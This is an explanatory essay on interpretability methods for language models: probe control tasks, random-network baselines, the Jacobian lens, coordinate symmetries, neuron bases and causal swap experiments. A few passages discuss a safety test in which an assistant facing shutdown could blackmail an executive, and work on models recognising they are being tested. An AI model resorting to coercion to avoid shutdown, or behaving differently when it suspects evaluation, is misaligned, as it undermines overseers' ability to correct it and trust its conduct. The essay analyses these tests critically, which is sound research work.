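### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe's high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the layer it reads, because a powerful enough classifier can learn almost any task from a vector that identifies the word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

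Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested part-of-speech probes on the 2018 language model ELMo, using both real labels and labels assigned to each word at random. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to ten neurons barely changed accuracy on the real labels but raised selectivity to 16.6 points.

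The control also changed the comparison between layers. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise the tag for each word. Accuracy alone therefore does not show which layer represents parts of speech better.

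Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe, which scored 74.48% on random labels. This score made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the random labels. If each label depends only on the word, a vector that identifies the word already contains the information needed to find the label.

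A control can also test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning would produce a correct answer when inserted into another run. States from earlier in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

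The Jacobian lens isn't trained on labels, so it cannot memorise them as a probe can. But claims about the structure it finds need another baseline, an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this baseline to sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few active "features" from a large learned set. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled feature and used that explanation to judge which tokens in a text activated the feature.

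In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in larger models. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell to near chance. A random network still preserves which token is at each position, and an autoencoder can find features in that information. In trained models, however, features responded to a wider range of tokens at higher layers, while features in random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer.

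Heap and colleagues did not test lenses. A lens on a fully random model would give unrelated words or perhaps the input word, so it would not produce "spider" from a prompt about webs. Heap and colleagues' result is more relevant to summary statistics, such as how few directions are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues count about 25 active J-lens vectors by comparing them with random directions. This comparison rules out chance alignment but not structure that even an untrained network would inherit from the text.

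### What the reader contributes

A suggestive word can appear in a readout by chance, because even a short prompt produces many readouts. With 20 tokens and 25 layers, there are 500 top-ten lists. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the lists are random, a given word has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each list, so it should appear an average of 0.05 times across the whole prompt. A reader who would be equally impressed by any of 30 related words should expect 1.5 appearances by chance. Words related to the text are more common in real readouts than in random lists, which makes suggestive coincidences even more likely.

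Gurnee and colleagues guard against chance hits to varying degrees. When they compared lenses, they fixed the word and position in advance but counted a hit at any layer. When they told Claude to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, they counted a hit at any layer and any position. The hit rate without the instruction was close to zero, so chance explains little of the result. Another control matters more for interpretation, because the target appeared almost as often when they merely mentioned a concept, or a sum to work out, as when they told Claude to concentrate on it. Someone who saw "orange" after Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits could easily attribute it to that instruction, when the effect came mostly from mentioning citrus fruits.

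The rule for counting a word as present can change an estimate of capacity. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, about six of them were in the readout's top 25 at each comma if appearing at any workspace layer counted. At a single layer, only one or two were.

A readout can also mislead when researchers choose which words to count after seeing the output. In one safety test, the model plays an assistant that could blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. To remove the model's recognition that the scenario was artificial, Gurnee and colleagues picked words such as "fake" and "fictional" from those that had appeared in the top 20 on the same six prompts. This is a sensible way to choose directions to ablate, but counting those words on those prompts would be a circular measure of how often the model suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*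 (2026) took its layers from the published workspace band, so its own labels could not influence the choice, and it included control sets of words. However, any mistake about where the band begins would also affect its results.

Even when the words in a readout are settled, their combined meaning can be unclear. At the end of the blackmail prompt, the readout included "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution". Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model considering coercion. But the words could also come from a model that recognises what kind of story it is reading, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 unmodified runs. The list doesn't show who threatens whom, or whether the model is entertaining the idea or rejecting it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens doesn't show how concepts are bound together.

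They also report that at some positions and layers, the top tokens make no sense to them. These tokens may be noise from the averaging, pieces of concepts that have no one-token name, or real content they fail to recognise. They say that most readouts in the workspace layers are interpretable, but they have not measured the share that are not. Without that figure, even many clear examples give little idea of how far to trust the next readout. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* grants that the workspace hypothesis made useful predictions about the lens but warns that it is easy to read too much into such after-the-fact analysis.

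One safeguard is to check whether the readout reveals anything that the text alone does not. In a comment under the same review, a reader describes using the lens to detect a hidden property in a model. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on the words in the transcript, and the difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. On control inputs without the property, the lens scored 0.591, which the reader counts as chance. This is one informal test, but striking readouts are usually presented without any comparison to a text-based method.

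### Does the workspace begin where the lens begins to work?

Gurnee and colleagues start the workspace at about 38% of Sonnet 4.5's depth. They rely largely on statistics that all change at around that point:

| Statistic | What it measures | First third of the model | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between layers | whether the J-lens vectors have the same pattern of similarities to one another at two layers | the layers resemble one another | the layers form a separate group |
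| Excess kurtosis | whether a few scores stand far out from the rest | near zero | high |
| Autocorrelation | whether the same top token recurs at nearby positions | about the same as for shuffled positions | well above that level |
| Effective dimensionality | the share of the residual stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors mostly occupy | small | large |

Excess kurtosis is the least familiar of these. For scores $s$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

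$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(s-m)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

The excess kurtosis of the token scores is zero if the scores follow a bell curve, and about 995 if one token in a thousand scores 1 and the others score 0. We would expect a value near zero in the early layers if the readouts there were noise.

The changes could mean that the workspace begins there, or that the lens begins to work there. Gurnee and colleagues raise the second possibility, writing that the changes may be "artifacts of the J-lens methodology."

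Agreement among the four statistics does little to settle this, because researchers calculate all four from the same lens, and one fault could produce all four patterns. Suppose the effects of most early directions cancel in the average, as with the switch. The matrix $J_\ell$ would then transmit only a few directions, and the J-lens vectors, the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, would be confined to a small part of the residual stream. Their similarities to one another would differ from those at higher layers. Most of an activation's content would fall outside that small part, so no token would stand out and the top token would change almost arbitrarily between positions. This could happen even if the layer were full of content that the model could express. The errors that Yan and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B, which grow with distance from the output, are consistent with this explanation.

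A real onset would produce the same statistics. If the early layers mainly work out grammar and join fragments into words, few of their directions would have a consistent effect on the model's later output. We need evidence from something other than the Jacobian lens to tell the two explanations apart.

Some of that evidence suggests that the lens is at fault. The R-lens recovers intermediate concepts in early layers of other models, and ablations support many of its directions. Other evidence suggests that the model itself changes. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that identified a similar range of layers from the entropy of the representations, and in their own experiment with ambiguous inputs, a measurement made without the lens changes at about the same depth. So something in the model probably does change about a third of the way up, but a change in how the model represents its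 input isn't necessarily the start of a store that many processes share.

The 38% boundary is also approximate, because Gurnee and colleagues examined only 25 evenly spaced layers, and the last one before the change is at about 33%. They note that this spacing makes the transition look sharper than it is, and that the transition is more gradual in some models. They call their choice of about 92% for the upper boundary somewhat post hoc, because they have no principled definition that separates workspace content from preparation of the next word.

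An untrained copy of the model would be a useful control because it has the same number of layers between each point and the output but no learned workspace. If its lens vectors also collapsed into a few dimensions in the first third, the method or the network's architecture could account for that part of the pattern. For now, 38% is best understood as the depth from which the Jacobian lens gives usable readouts in Sonnet 4.5. If the model has a workspace, it may begin earlier, where this lens cannot detect it, or later, if content becomes readable before many processes share it.

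## How far the results depend on the chosen vocabulary and coordinates

A lens describes an activation in one model's vocabulary, which engineers fixed before training and could have chosen differently. The numbers in the residual stream are also partly arbitrary, because a model could do the same computation with quite different ones. Only some findings about the J-space would hold under other choices of vocabulary and coordinates.

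### Rotating and stretching the residual stream

Suppose we rotate every activation in a model by the same matrix $R$, which turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. We also multiply each matrix that writes to the residual stream by $R$, and each matrix that reads from it by $R^{-1}$, which undoes the rotation. Every attention head and neuron then receives the same input as before, and the model writes the same text. The Jacobian becomes $RJ_\ell R^{-1}$ and the unembedding becomes $W_U R^{-1}$, so the lens scores stay the same too:

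$$(W_U R^{-1})(R J_\ell R^{-1})(R h_\ell) = W_U J_\ell h_\ell$$

The individual entries differ in the rotated copy. If the 512th number in the residual stream tracked Spanish in the original model, it would generally not do so in the copy, even though the two models produce the same output. But the J-space's share of an activation is the same in both models, and so are the angles between J-lens vectors.

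Stretching the axes by unequal amounts distorts measurements more. The activation $(3,1)$ has a squared length of 10, with 90% of it on the first axis. If we triple the second coordinate of every activation and divide by three every weight that multiplies it, the model computes the same thing as before, leaving normalisation aside. But the activation is now $(3,3)$, with only 50% of its squared length on the first axis, and its cosine with that axis drops from 0.95 to 0.71. The lens scores still do not change, because the second coordinate of each J-lens vector shrinks by the same factor of three.

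Ablations are less robust than readouts to stretching the coordinates. Researchers ablate a token's direction by subtracting the activation's component along it, which leaves only the part at right angles to that direction. Stretching changes which directions are at right angles, so it can change what remains. If the J-lens vector is $(1,1)$, ablating it from $(3,1)$ leaves $(1,-1)$. After the stretch, the same procedure leaves a vector that converts back to $(-0.6, 0.6)$ in the original coordinates. Both results give the token a score of zero, but a later part of the model that reads the first number would receive 1 without the stretch and −0.6 with it.

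Normalisation layers rule out most such stretches in a real transformer. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its length. A rotation does not change this length, but the stretch changes it by a factor that differs between activations, which no fixed change to the weights can undo. For example, it raises the length of $(3,1)$ from 3.16 to 4.24 but leaves that of $(3,0)$ at 3. The exact symmetries that remain are essentially rotations, reflections and a uniform change of scale. Some models also subtract the average of the vector's entries first. A rotation must then leave one direction unchanged, unless someone rewrites the weights to do the subtraction.

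Cosines and variance shares are therefore real properties of a trained model, but ordinary length may not measure what matters in the model's computation. Researchers can measure activations on a different scale, which will change their percentages.

### Why the J-space is not a subspace

A subspace, such as a plane through the origin, contains the sum of any two of its vectors and the negative of each. The J-space has neither property. Gurnee and colleagues define it, for a sparsity limit $k$, as the set of all points

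$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0,\; |S| = k$$

where $v_i$ is the J-lens vector of token $i$ and $S$ can be any set of $k$ tokens. Each choice of $S$ gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of the cones. With 100,000 tokens and $k = 25$, there are about $10^{100}$ of them.

In a toy model with two numbers, let "red" have the vector $(1,0)$ and "fruit" the vector $(0,1)$. If the sparsity limit $k$ is 1, both vectors belong to the J-space, but their sum $(1,1)$ does not. Neither does $(-1,0)$, because coefficients cannot be negative. If $k = 2$, every point with no negative coordinates belongs. Claude has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors may span the whole stream. If they do, every activation could count as part of the J-space without the sparsity limit and the ban on negative coefficients.

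The surplus of vectors also means that an activation can have several descriptions. Add a third token, "cherry", with the vector $(1,1)$. The activation $(1,1)$ is now either "red" plus "fruit" or "cherry" alone. A preference for fewer tokens would select "cherry", but it cannot settle every case:

$$(2,1) = 2\,(1,0) + (0,1) = (1,0) + (1,1)$$

Both descriptions use two tokens. A procedure that starts with the best-aligned vector would pick "cherry" first and end up with "red" and "cherry". Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, an algorithm of this kind, so their lists of active tokens depend partly on the order in which it picks them.

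The token scores do not have this ambiguity. Each score is the inner product of the activation with a token's direction, so the same activation has definite scores for "red", "fruit" and "cherry". But if one later component responds to the cherry direction and another to the red one, there may be no answer to which tokens the activation is made of.

### What "at most 10% of the variance" means

Gurnee and colleagues measure the J-space's share of an activation by approximating the activations at each layer with $k$ J-lens vectors, where $k$ is the typical number active at that layer. They compute the fraction of the variance that this approximation reproduces and subtract the fraction that a random set of directions of the same size would reproduce. The difference never exceeds 10% in the workspace layers they tested.

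This figure depends on $k$ and on the vocabulary, since raising $k or adding vectors can only improve the best approximation. It also depends on the scale of the coordinates. If one number in the residual stream has a standard deviation of 3 and another has a standard deviation of 1, the first has 90% of their combined variance. Whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, gives each number half. The oracle lens's 31% is a share of whitened variance, measured on Claude Haiku 4.5, so it does not show that the oracle lens captures three times as much as the J-lens.

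A part of the activation that accounts for little of the variance can still determine what the model outputs. The other 90% of the variance also includes information about the subject at hand. Gurnee and colleagues recorded Claude's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" some concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. A median of 6% to 7% of the resulting vector's variance lay in the J-space. Most of what distinguished one concept from the others was therefore outside the J-space, whether as detail that has no short name or in a format that the J-lens doesn't read.

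Counting features gives yet another figure. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to check whether the direction of each feature learned by a sparse autoencoder pointed sharply at a few tokens. After they removed features that mostly push the model towards its next token, the share that passed peaked at about 15% of the dictionary.

They also propose a way to compare the J-space with a rival set of vectors. Let $d_F(x)$ be the distance from an activation $x$ to the nearest point that the set $F$ allows. The gap between two sets is the typical difference between their distances over the activations that the model actually produces:

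$$\Delta(F,G) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\big[(d_F(x) - d_G(x))^2\big]}$$

Two sets can have a small gap and still give different readings. If $F$ contains only multiples of "red" and $G$ only multiples of "fruit", both are at a distance of 1 from $(1,1)$, so the gap on that activation is zero even though $F$ describes it as "red" and $G$ as "fruit". The problem is worse when neither set explains much. If each accounts for at most 10% of every activation's squared length, all the distances lie between 95% and 100% of its length, so the two sets count as close whatever they contain.

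### A vocabulary is a choice of frame

A vocabulary's tokens reflect how often strings of letters occur in text, which is only loosely related to the concepts a model uses. "Dog" and "dog" may be separate tokens with separate J-lens vectors, while "photosynthesis" is not a single token and so has no vector. When the answer to a two-step question depended on the concept of photosynthesis, the closest J-lens readout was the fragment "phot". A single direction in the model can also appear as several tokens. One autoencoder feature for numerical limits had "limits", "Limit", "limit" and the accented fragment "lím" among its top tokens. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that such redundancy inflates the count of active concepts.

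A model with the same internal organisation but a different vocabulary would have a different J-space. The vocabulary affects interventions as well as readouts. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and it answered "Russian". For Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, the J-lens has vectors only for the opening fragments "tch" and "beeth", and editing those did not change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues also extended the J-lens to longer words. This template lens has one vector for each composer, and swapping Tchaikovsky's for Beethoven's changed the answer to "German". Someone with only the J-lens might have concluded that Claude doesn't use a representation of the composer to answer the question.

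With $\mu_w$ for the average activation before a word $w$, $\mu$ for the average before other words and $\Sigma$ for the covariance, the template lens's vector is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Dividing by the covariance makes differences in a word's scores between activations independent of how we stretch the axes, except for the effect of the small stabilising constant $\lambda$. The results still depend on which words we choose, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. Even when the next word was among those chosen, the lens ranked it in its top ten only 67% of the time at the final layer.

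Even a longer list of words would not show who threatens whom in the blackmail scenario. Addition ignores order, so "dog" plus "chases" plus "cat" is the same vector whoever does the chasing. A model could track roles by using one direction for a dog that chases and another for a dog being chased. Both would probably make the model more likely to say "dog", so the lens would show the same word for each. The oracle lens recovers some of this structure because it writes phrases. For a buggy program, one of its phrases was "delete keys while iterating", which connects the action to the circumstance that makes it an error.

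For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues distinguish the J-space from the model's "true workspace", which they think the J-lens captures only approximately and incompletely. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues make the same distinction in their invited commentary. In the early workspace layers, the next MLP block amplified the autoencoder features best aligned with the J-space even more strongly than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that those features may lie closer to the underlying workspace directions because they are not tied to single tokens.

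The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the workspace hypothesis harder to refute. If some flexible reasoning doesn't depend on the J-space, a defender can say that it used a part of the true workspace that the lens missed. Adding vectors for more phrases doesn't solve this by itself, because each addition enlarges the J-space, and a large enough set would include content that nobody would want to call part of the workspace. A fair test would fix the vocabulary and the sparsity limit before seeing which tasks fail.

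### Do multilingual models think in English?

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of open models trained mostly on English. They gave it tasks such as translating a French word into Chinese, with no English in the prompt. In the middle layers, the English word for the answer had a higher probability than the Chinese word, which became more probable only near the final layer. Wendler and colleagues concluded that the middle layers use an abstract space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages. This is a more cautious conclusion than that the model translates the prompt into English, works out the answer in English, and translates it back.

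A lens can read out English words on a Chinese prompt even if the underlying concept belongs to no language. Suppose that one direction means largeness and raises the score of whichever word for "big" suits the text. If nine in ten of the texts used to compute a Jacobian lens are English and the rest are Chinese, the direction's average effect is 0.9 on the English word and 0.1 on the Chinese one. The lens applies the same average to every prompt, so the readout is "big" even when the prompt is Chinese. The logit lens would also favor the English word if the shared direction happened to lie closer to that word's row of the unembedding than to the Chinese word's.

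Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar sequence in Claude. On a multilingual prompt about opposites, both the Jacobian and logit lenses gave "opposite", then "big" or "large", and finally the answer in Chinese. But when Claude Opus 4.5 read fake search results in another test, the Chinese character for "fake" appeared alongside the English words "fake" and "fraud", which few people would take as evidence that Claude was thinking in Chinese.

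Interventions provide better evidence. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2025), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues inserted activations from one translation prompt into another. They could change either the concept or the output language without changing the other. When they inserted the average of a concept's activations across several languages, translation improved. The improvement would be surprising if the model relied on a specifically English representation, since averaging should have blurred it.

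Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found contrary evidence in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. When they pushed models' activations towards a topic while the models wrote in other languages, directions computed from English text worked better than those computed from the language in use. English seems to have some causal advantage, at least in the models they tested. The two results are compatible if languages share a representation shaped most by English training text. Neither result implies that the model composes English sentences internally, and a list of English tokens cannot show that it does.

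### Individual neurons as natural units

Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, those inside an MLP block are not arbitrary, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately and rotating the values first would change the result. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, note that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Writing an activation as the sum of these contributions, the attention heads' outputs and the original token vector gives an exact record of how the model built it. This record needs no sparsity limit or vocabulary, but later layers receive only the total.

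Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. But the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. If two neurons represent one concept as $(1,1)$ and another as $(1,-1)$, each neuron responds to both concepts, even though the concepts are at right angles and don't interfere.

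Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread its classic examples. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures look to Cammarata like a single job that broadened during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. The percentages come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on the treatment of weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

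Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which activates only some of its neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions of the neurons, a second model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

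The sparsity result may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold, so an explanation that lists every neuron involved would get longer as models grow. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, an early image classifier, whose neurons describe its representations less well than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most.

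Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, study what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it respond. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, each output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This complicates the idea that coordinates drift from layer to layer, which Belrose and colleagues used to explain some failures of the logit lens. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

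If these findings hold up, neurons offer a check on the J-space that doesn't start from a list of tokens. The check still partly depends on the vocabulary, because Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens to interpret what each neuron adds. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron has one role if roles are defined by the token it promotes, but two unrelated roles if they are defined by whom or what the name refers to.

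## Whether the model uses what the lens reads

Researchers test whether a model uses the content of a readout by changing an activation in an intermediate layer, letting the remaining layers run, and comparing the output with that of an unmodified run.

### Steering, ablation, swaps and clamping

Gurnee and colleagues intervene in four ways. Steering adds a multiple of a token's J-lens vector $v$ to the activation, at one or more layers and positions:

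$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Ablation removes the activation's component along the vector. For a vector of length 1, this gives

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

A swap exchanges two concepts, such as "spider" and "ant". Let the matrix $V$ have their two J-lens vectors as its columns. The lens coordinates $c$ are the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to the activation, and a matrix called the pseudoinverse computes them: $c = V^\dagger h$. If $\sigma(c)$ stands for the same two numbers in reverse order, the new activation is

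$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, "spider" has the vector $(1,0,0)$, and "ant" has the vector $(0,1,0)$. The activation $(3,1,5)$ then has the lens coordinates $(3,1)$. To reverse them to $(1,3)$, the swap adds $(-2,2,0)$ to the activation, which produces $(1,3,5)$. The third number stays at 5. It represents everything else in the activation, such as the fact that the question is about legs.

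Real J-lens vectors overlap, and the pseudoinverse accounts for this. If the vector for "ant" were $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, an activation with three units of "spider" and one of "ant" would be $(3.6, 0.8, 5)$, and the swap would change it to $(2.8, 2.4, 5)$. Using inner products to measure the amounts in the original activation would give 3.6 and 2.8 instead of 3 and 1, because each inner product also includes the other vector's overlap.

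A swap only exchanges two coordinates, so it does nothing if they are equal and very little if "spider" is only slightly stronger than "ant". A failed swap may therefore mean that the model stores the concept along some other direction. Gurnee and colleagues think this explains some of their failed swaps, and in some experiments they double the size of the change.

Clamping holds chosen coordinates at the values they had in an undisturbed run while the researcher changes something else. It tests whether the change affects the answer through those coordinates. If changing one part of the activation affects the answer only by altering the J-space in later layers, clamping the J-space coordinates there should remove the effect.

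### Changing what the model reports

In the simplest experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it in a single word. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout, and the model then said "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every position, it said "Rugby" instead. In a larger version, they chose replacements from outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the swap reliably moved those replacements towards the top of the model's answers.

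Another experiment examined content that the model was not about to say. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. In one test, they implanted no thought and made the model begin its answer by claiming to have detected one. The most likely next word was "elephant". "Elephant" also ranked high in the readout at an earlier comma in the prompt, so they suspected that the model was drawing its report from J-space content at earlier positions. They then tested 100 concepts separately, adding each one's J-lens vector throughout the user's message. The model named the added concept in most trials. It said "lightning" only when its answer called for the name of the thought, so that vector did not simply push the model to say the word at every point.

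Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether other directions for "rugby" or "lightning" would work as well as the J-lens vectors. They split each concept vector from their "Tell me about" prompts into a J-space component, which was the best approximation from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder, which held most of the variance. They then rescaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps. The J-space component brought the replacement into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 88% for the plain J-lens vectors and 5% for the remainder. In the implanted-thought experiment, the J-space component worked nearly as well as the plain vectors, while the remainder rarely led to a report even at several times the strength.

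### Changing a step on the way to an answer

Swapping "spider" for "ant", which changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6, altered a concept that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues ran the same kind of swap on 50 two-hop prompts, in which the model has to work out one unstated fact to reach another. They picked each replacement at random from the same category as the original and counted a success if the replacement's answer became the model's top choice. The success rate was 54% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

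Three single cases go beyond factual recall:

- When Claude continued a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the readout at the start of the second line showed "fight", and the line ended in "the coming fight". After a swap of "fight" for "light", it ended in "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.
- A prompt in Chinese asked for the opposite of "small". Swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long".
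- A prompt described a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The readout contained words for repeating the choice in the happy version and for switching in the sad one. When the researchers exchanged these words, the model's choice flipped in both directions.

Huang and Wang report similar results for models that take images as well as text. They redirected the models' answers to multi-step reasoning questions, and the effects of their interventions generally grew when they represented a concept by more token directions. One token's vector evidently captures only part of what these models use.

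In a test that did not start from the lens, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each unstated concept in 90 two-hop prompts. For China, for example, they averaged the model's activations over prompts with different clues to China and different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. The best approximation from 25 J-lens vectors typically explained only 10% to 15% of a probe's variance, but swapping that part redirected the answer about as often as swapping the plain J-lens vectors did.

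| What the researchers swapped | Verbal report: replacement among the top five answers | Two-hop questions: replacement's answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of a separately built vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

### What the controls rule out

A simpler explanation for the two-hop swaps is that the J-lens vector for France might contain a little of the vector for Paris, in which case swapping the country would also swap some of the answer. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considers a related possibility. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might derive a general "Frenchness" from the champagne and a "capital city" component from the question,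 and add the two to get Paris. It would then not need to identify the country as a separate step.

If either explanation is right, swapping the country indirectly swaps the answer, so the two swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers. Nanda accepts this as good evidence against both explanations in Claude. But when Nanda's team tried the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were linearly related in that model. If so, the deflationary explanation is correct for some models and questions, and each new claim about a two-hop swap needs its own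 timing control.

Comparing the J-space component with the remainder addresses a different concern, that any representation of the concept would have had the same effect. The verbal-report experiment rescales the two parts to the same size, so neither could have worked better only because it was a larger perturbation. Gurnee and colleagues also match perturbation sizes in other experiments, including some that ablate much of the J-space at once.

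The remainder may have achieved its 28% on two-hop questions indirectly, through the J-space. A later layer could read the remainder, compute the new concept from it and write that concept into the J-space, where it would affect the answer. When the researchers clamped the relevant J-space coordinates, the success rate fell to 6%, which suggests that most of the successes depended on this route.

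However, clamping the J-space not only blocks a route but also holds the original concept in place. Suppose that the J-space contributes 1 point to the lead of "Beijing" over "Paris" and the remainder contributes 0.5. If we replace China with France in the remainder and clamp the J-space, the lead becomes $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and the model still answers "Beijing". The success rate would be zero even though a third of the original lead came directly from the remainder. We can therefore conclude from the 6% success rate that the remainder seldom overrides the J-space, but not how much it contributes when the two agree, as they normally do.

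### How much the definition of the lens guarantees

The definition of a J-lens vector already refers to its effect on the model's words, so some causal effect is certain before anyone runs an experiment. Let $g$ be the gradient of a token's score in one particular context, which is the direction in which a small push raises the score fastest. A push of $\varepsilon v$ changes the score by about $\varepsilon\, g \cdot v$. Apart from normalisation, the J-lens vector $v$ is the average of $g$ over contexts, so the average change is

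$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\, g \cdot v] = \varepsilon\,\lVert v \rVert^2$$

This is positive for any nonzero $v$, even in a model with no workspace or with random weights. So a model's tendency to say "rugby" when steered along the "rugby" vector is not evidence of a special store.

The verbal-report experiments are closest to what the lens's definition guarantees, and Gurnee and colleagues say they expected some relationship there by construction. The remainder's poor performance is also weaker evidence than it seems. The remainder is what is left of a concept's representation after the researchers subtract the J-lens vectors they fitted to it, so it is roughly at right angles to those vectors. They would normally include the vector for the concept's name, in which case the remainder's average first-order effect on saying the name is close to zero. Large changes to the representation can have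 effects that the average derivative misses, so the 5% figure was not guaranteed, but a low figure was likely however the model is organised, even with the two parts matched in size.

Ablating J-lens directions disturbs the output about twice as much as ablating logit-lens or tuned-lens directions, but only the J-lens directions are chosen for their average effect on the output.

The definition implies that adding "ant" makes the model more likely to say "ant", but not that the effect will pass through an intermediate step and lead the model to say "6".

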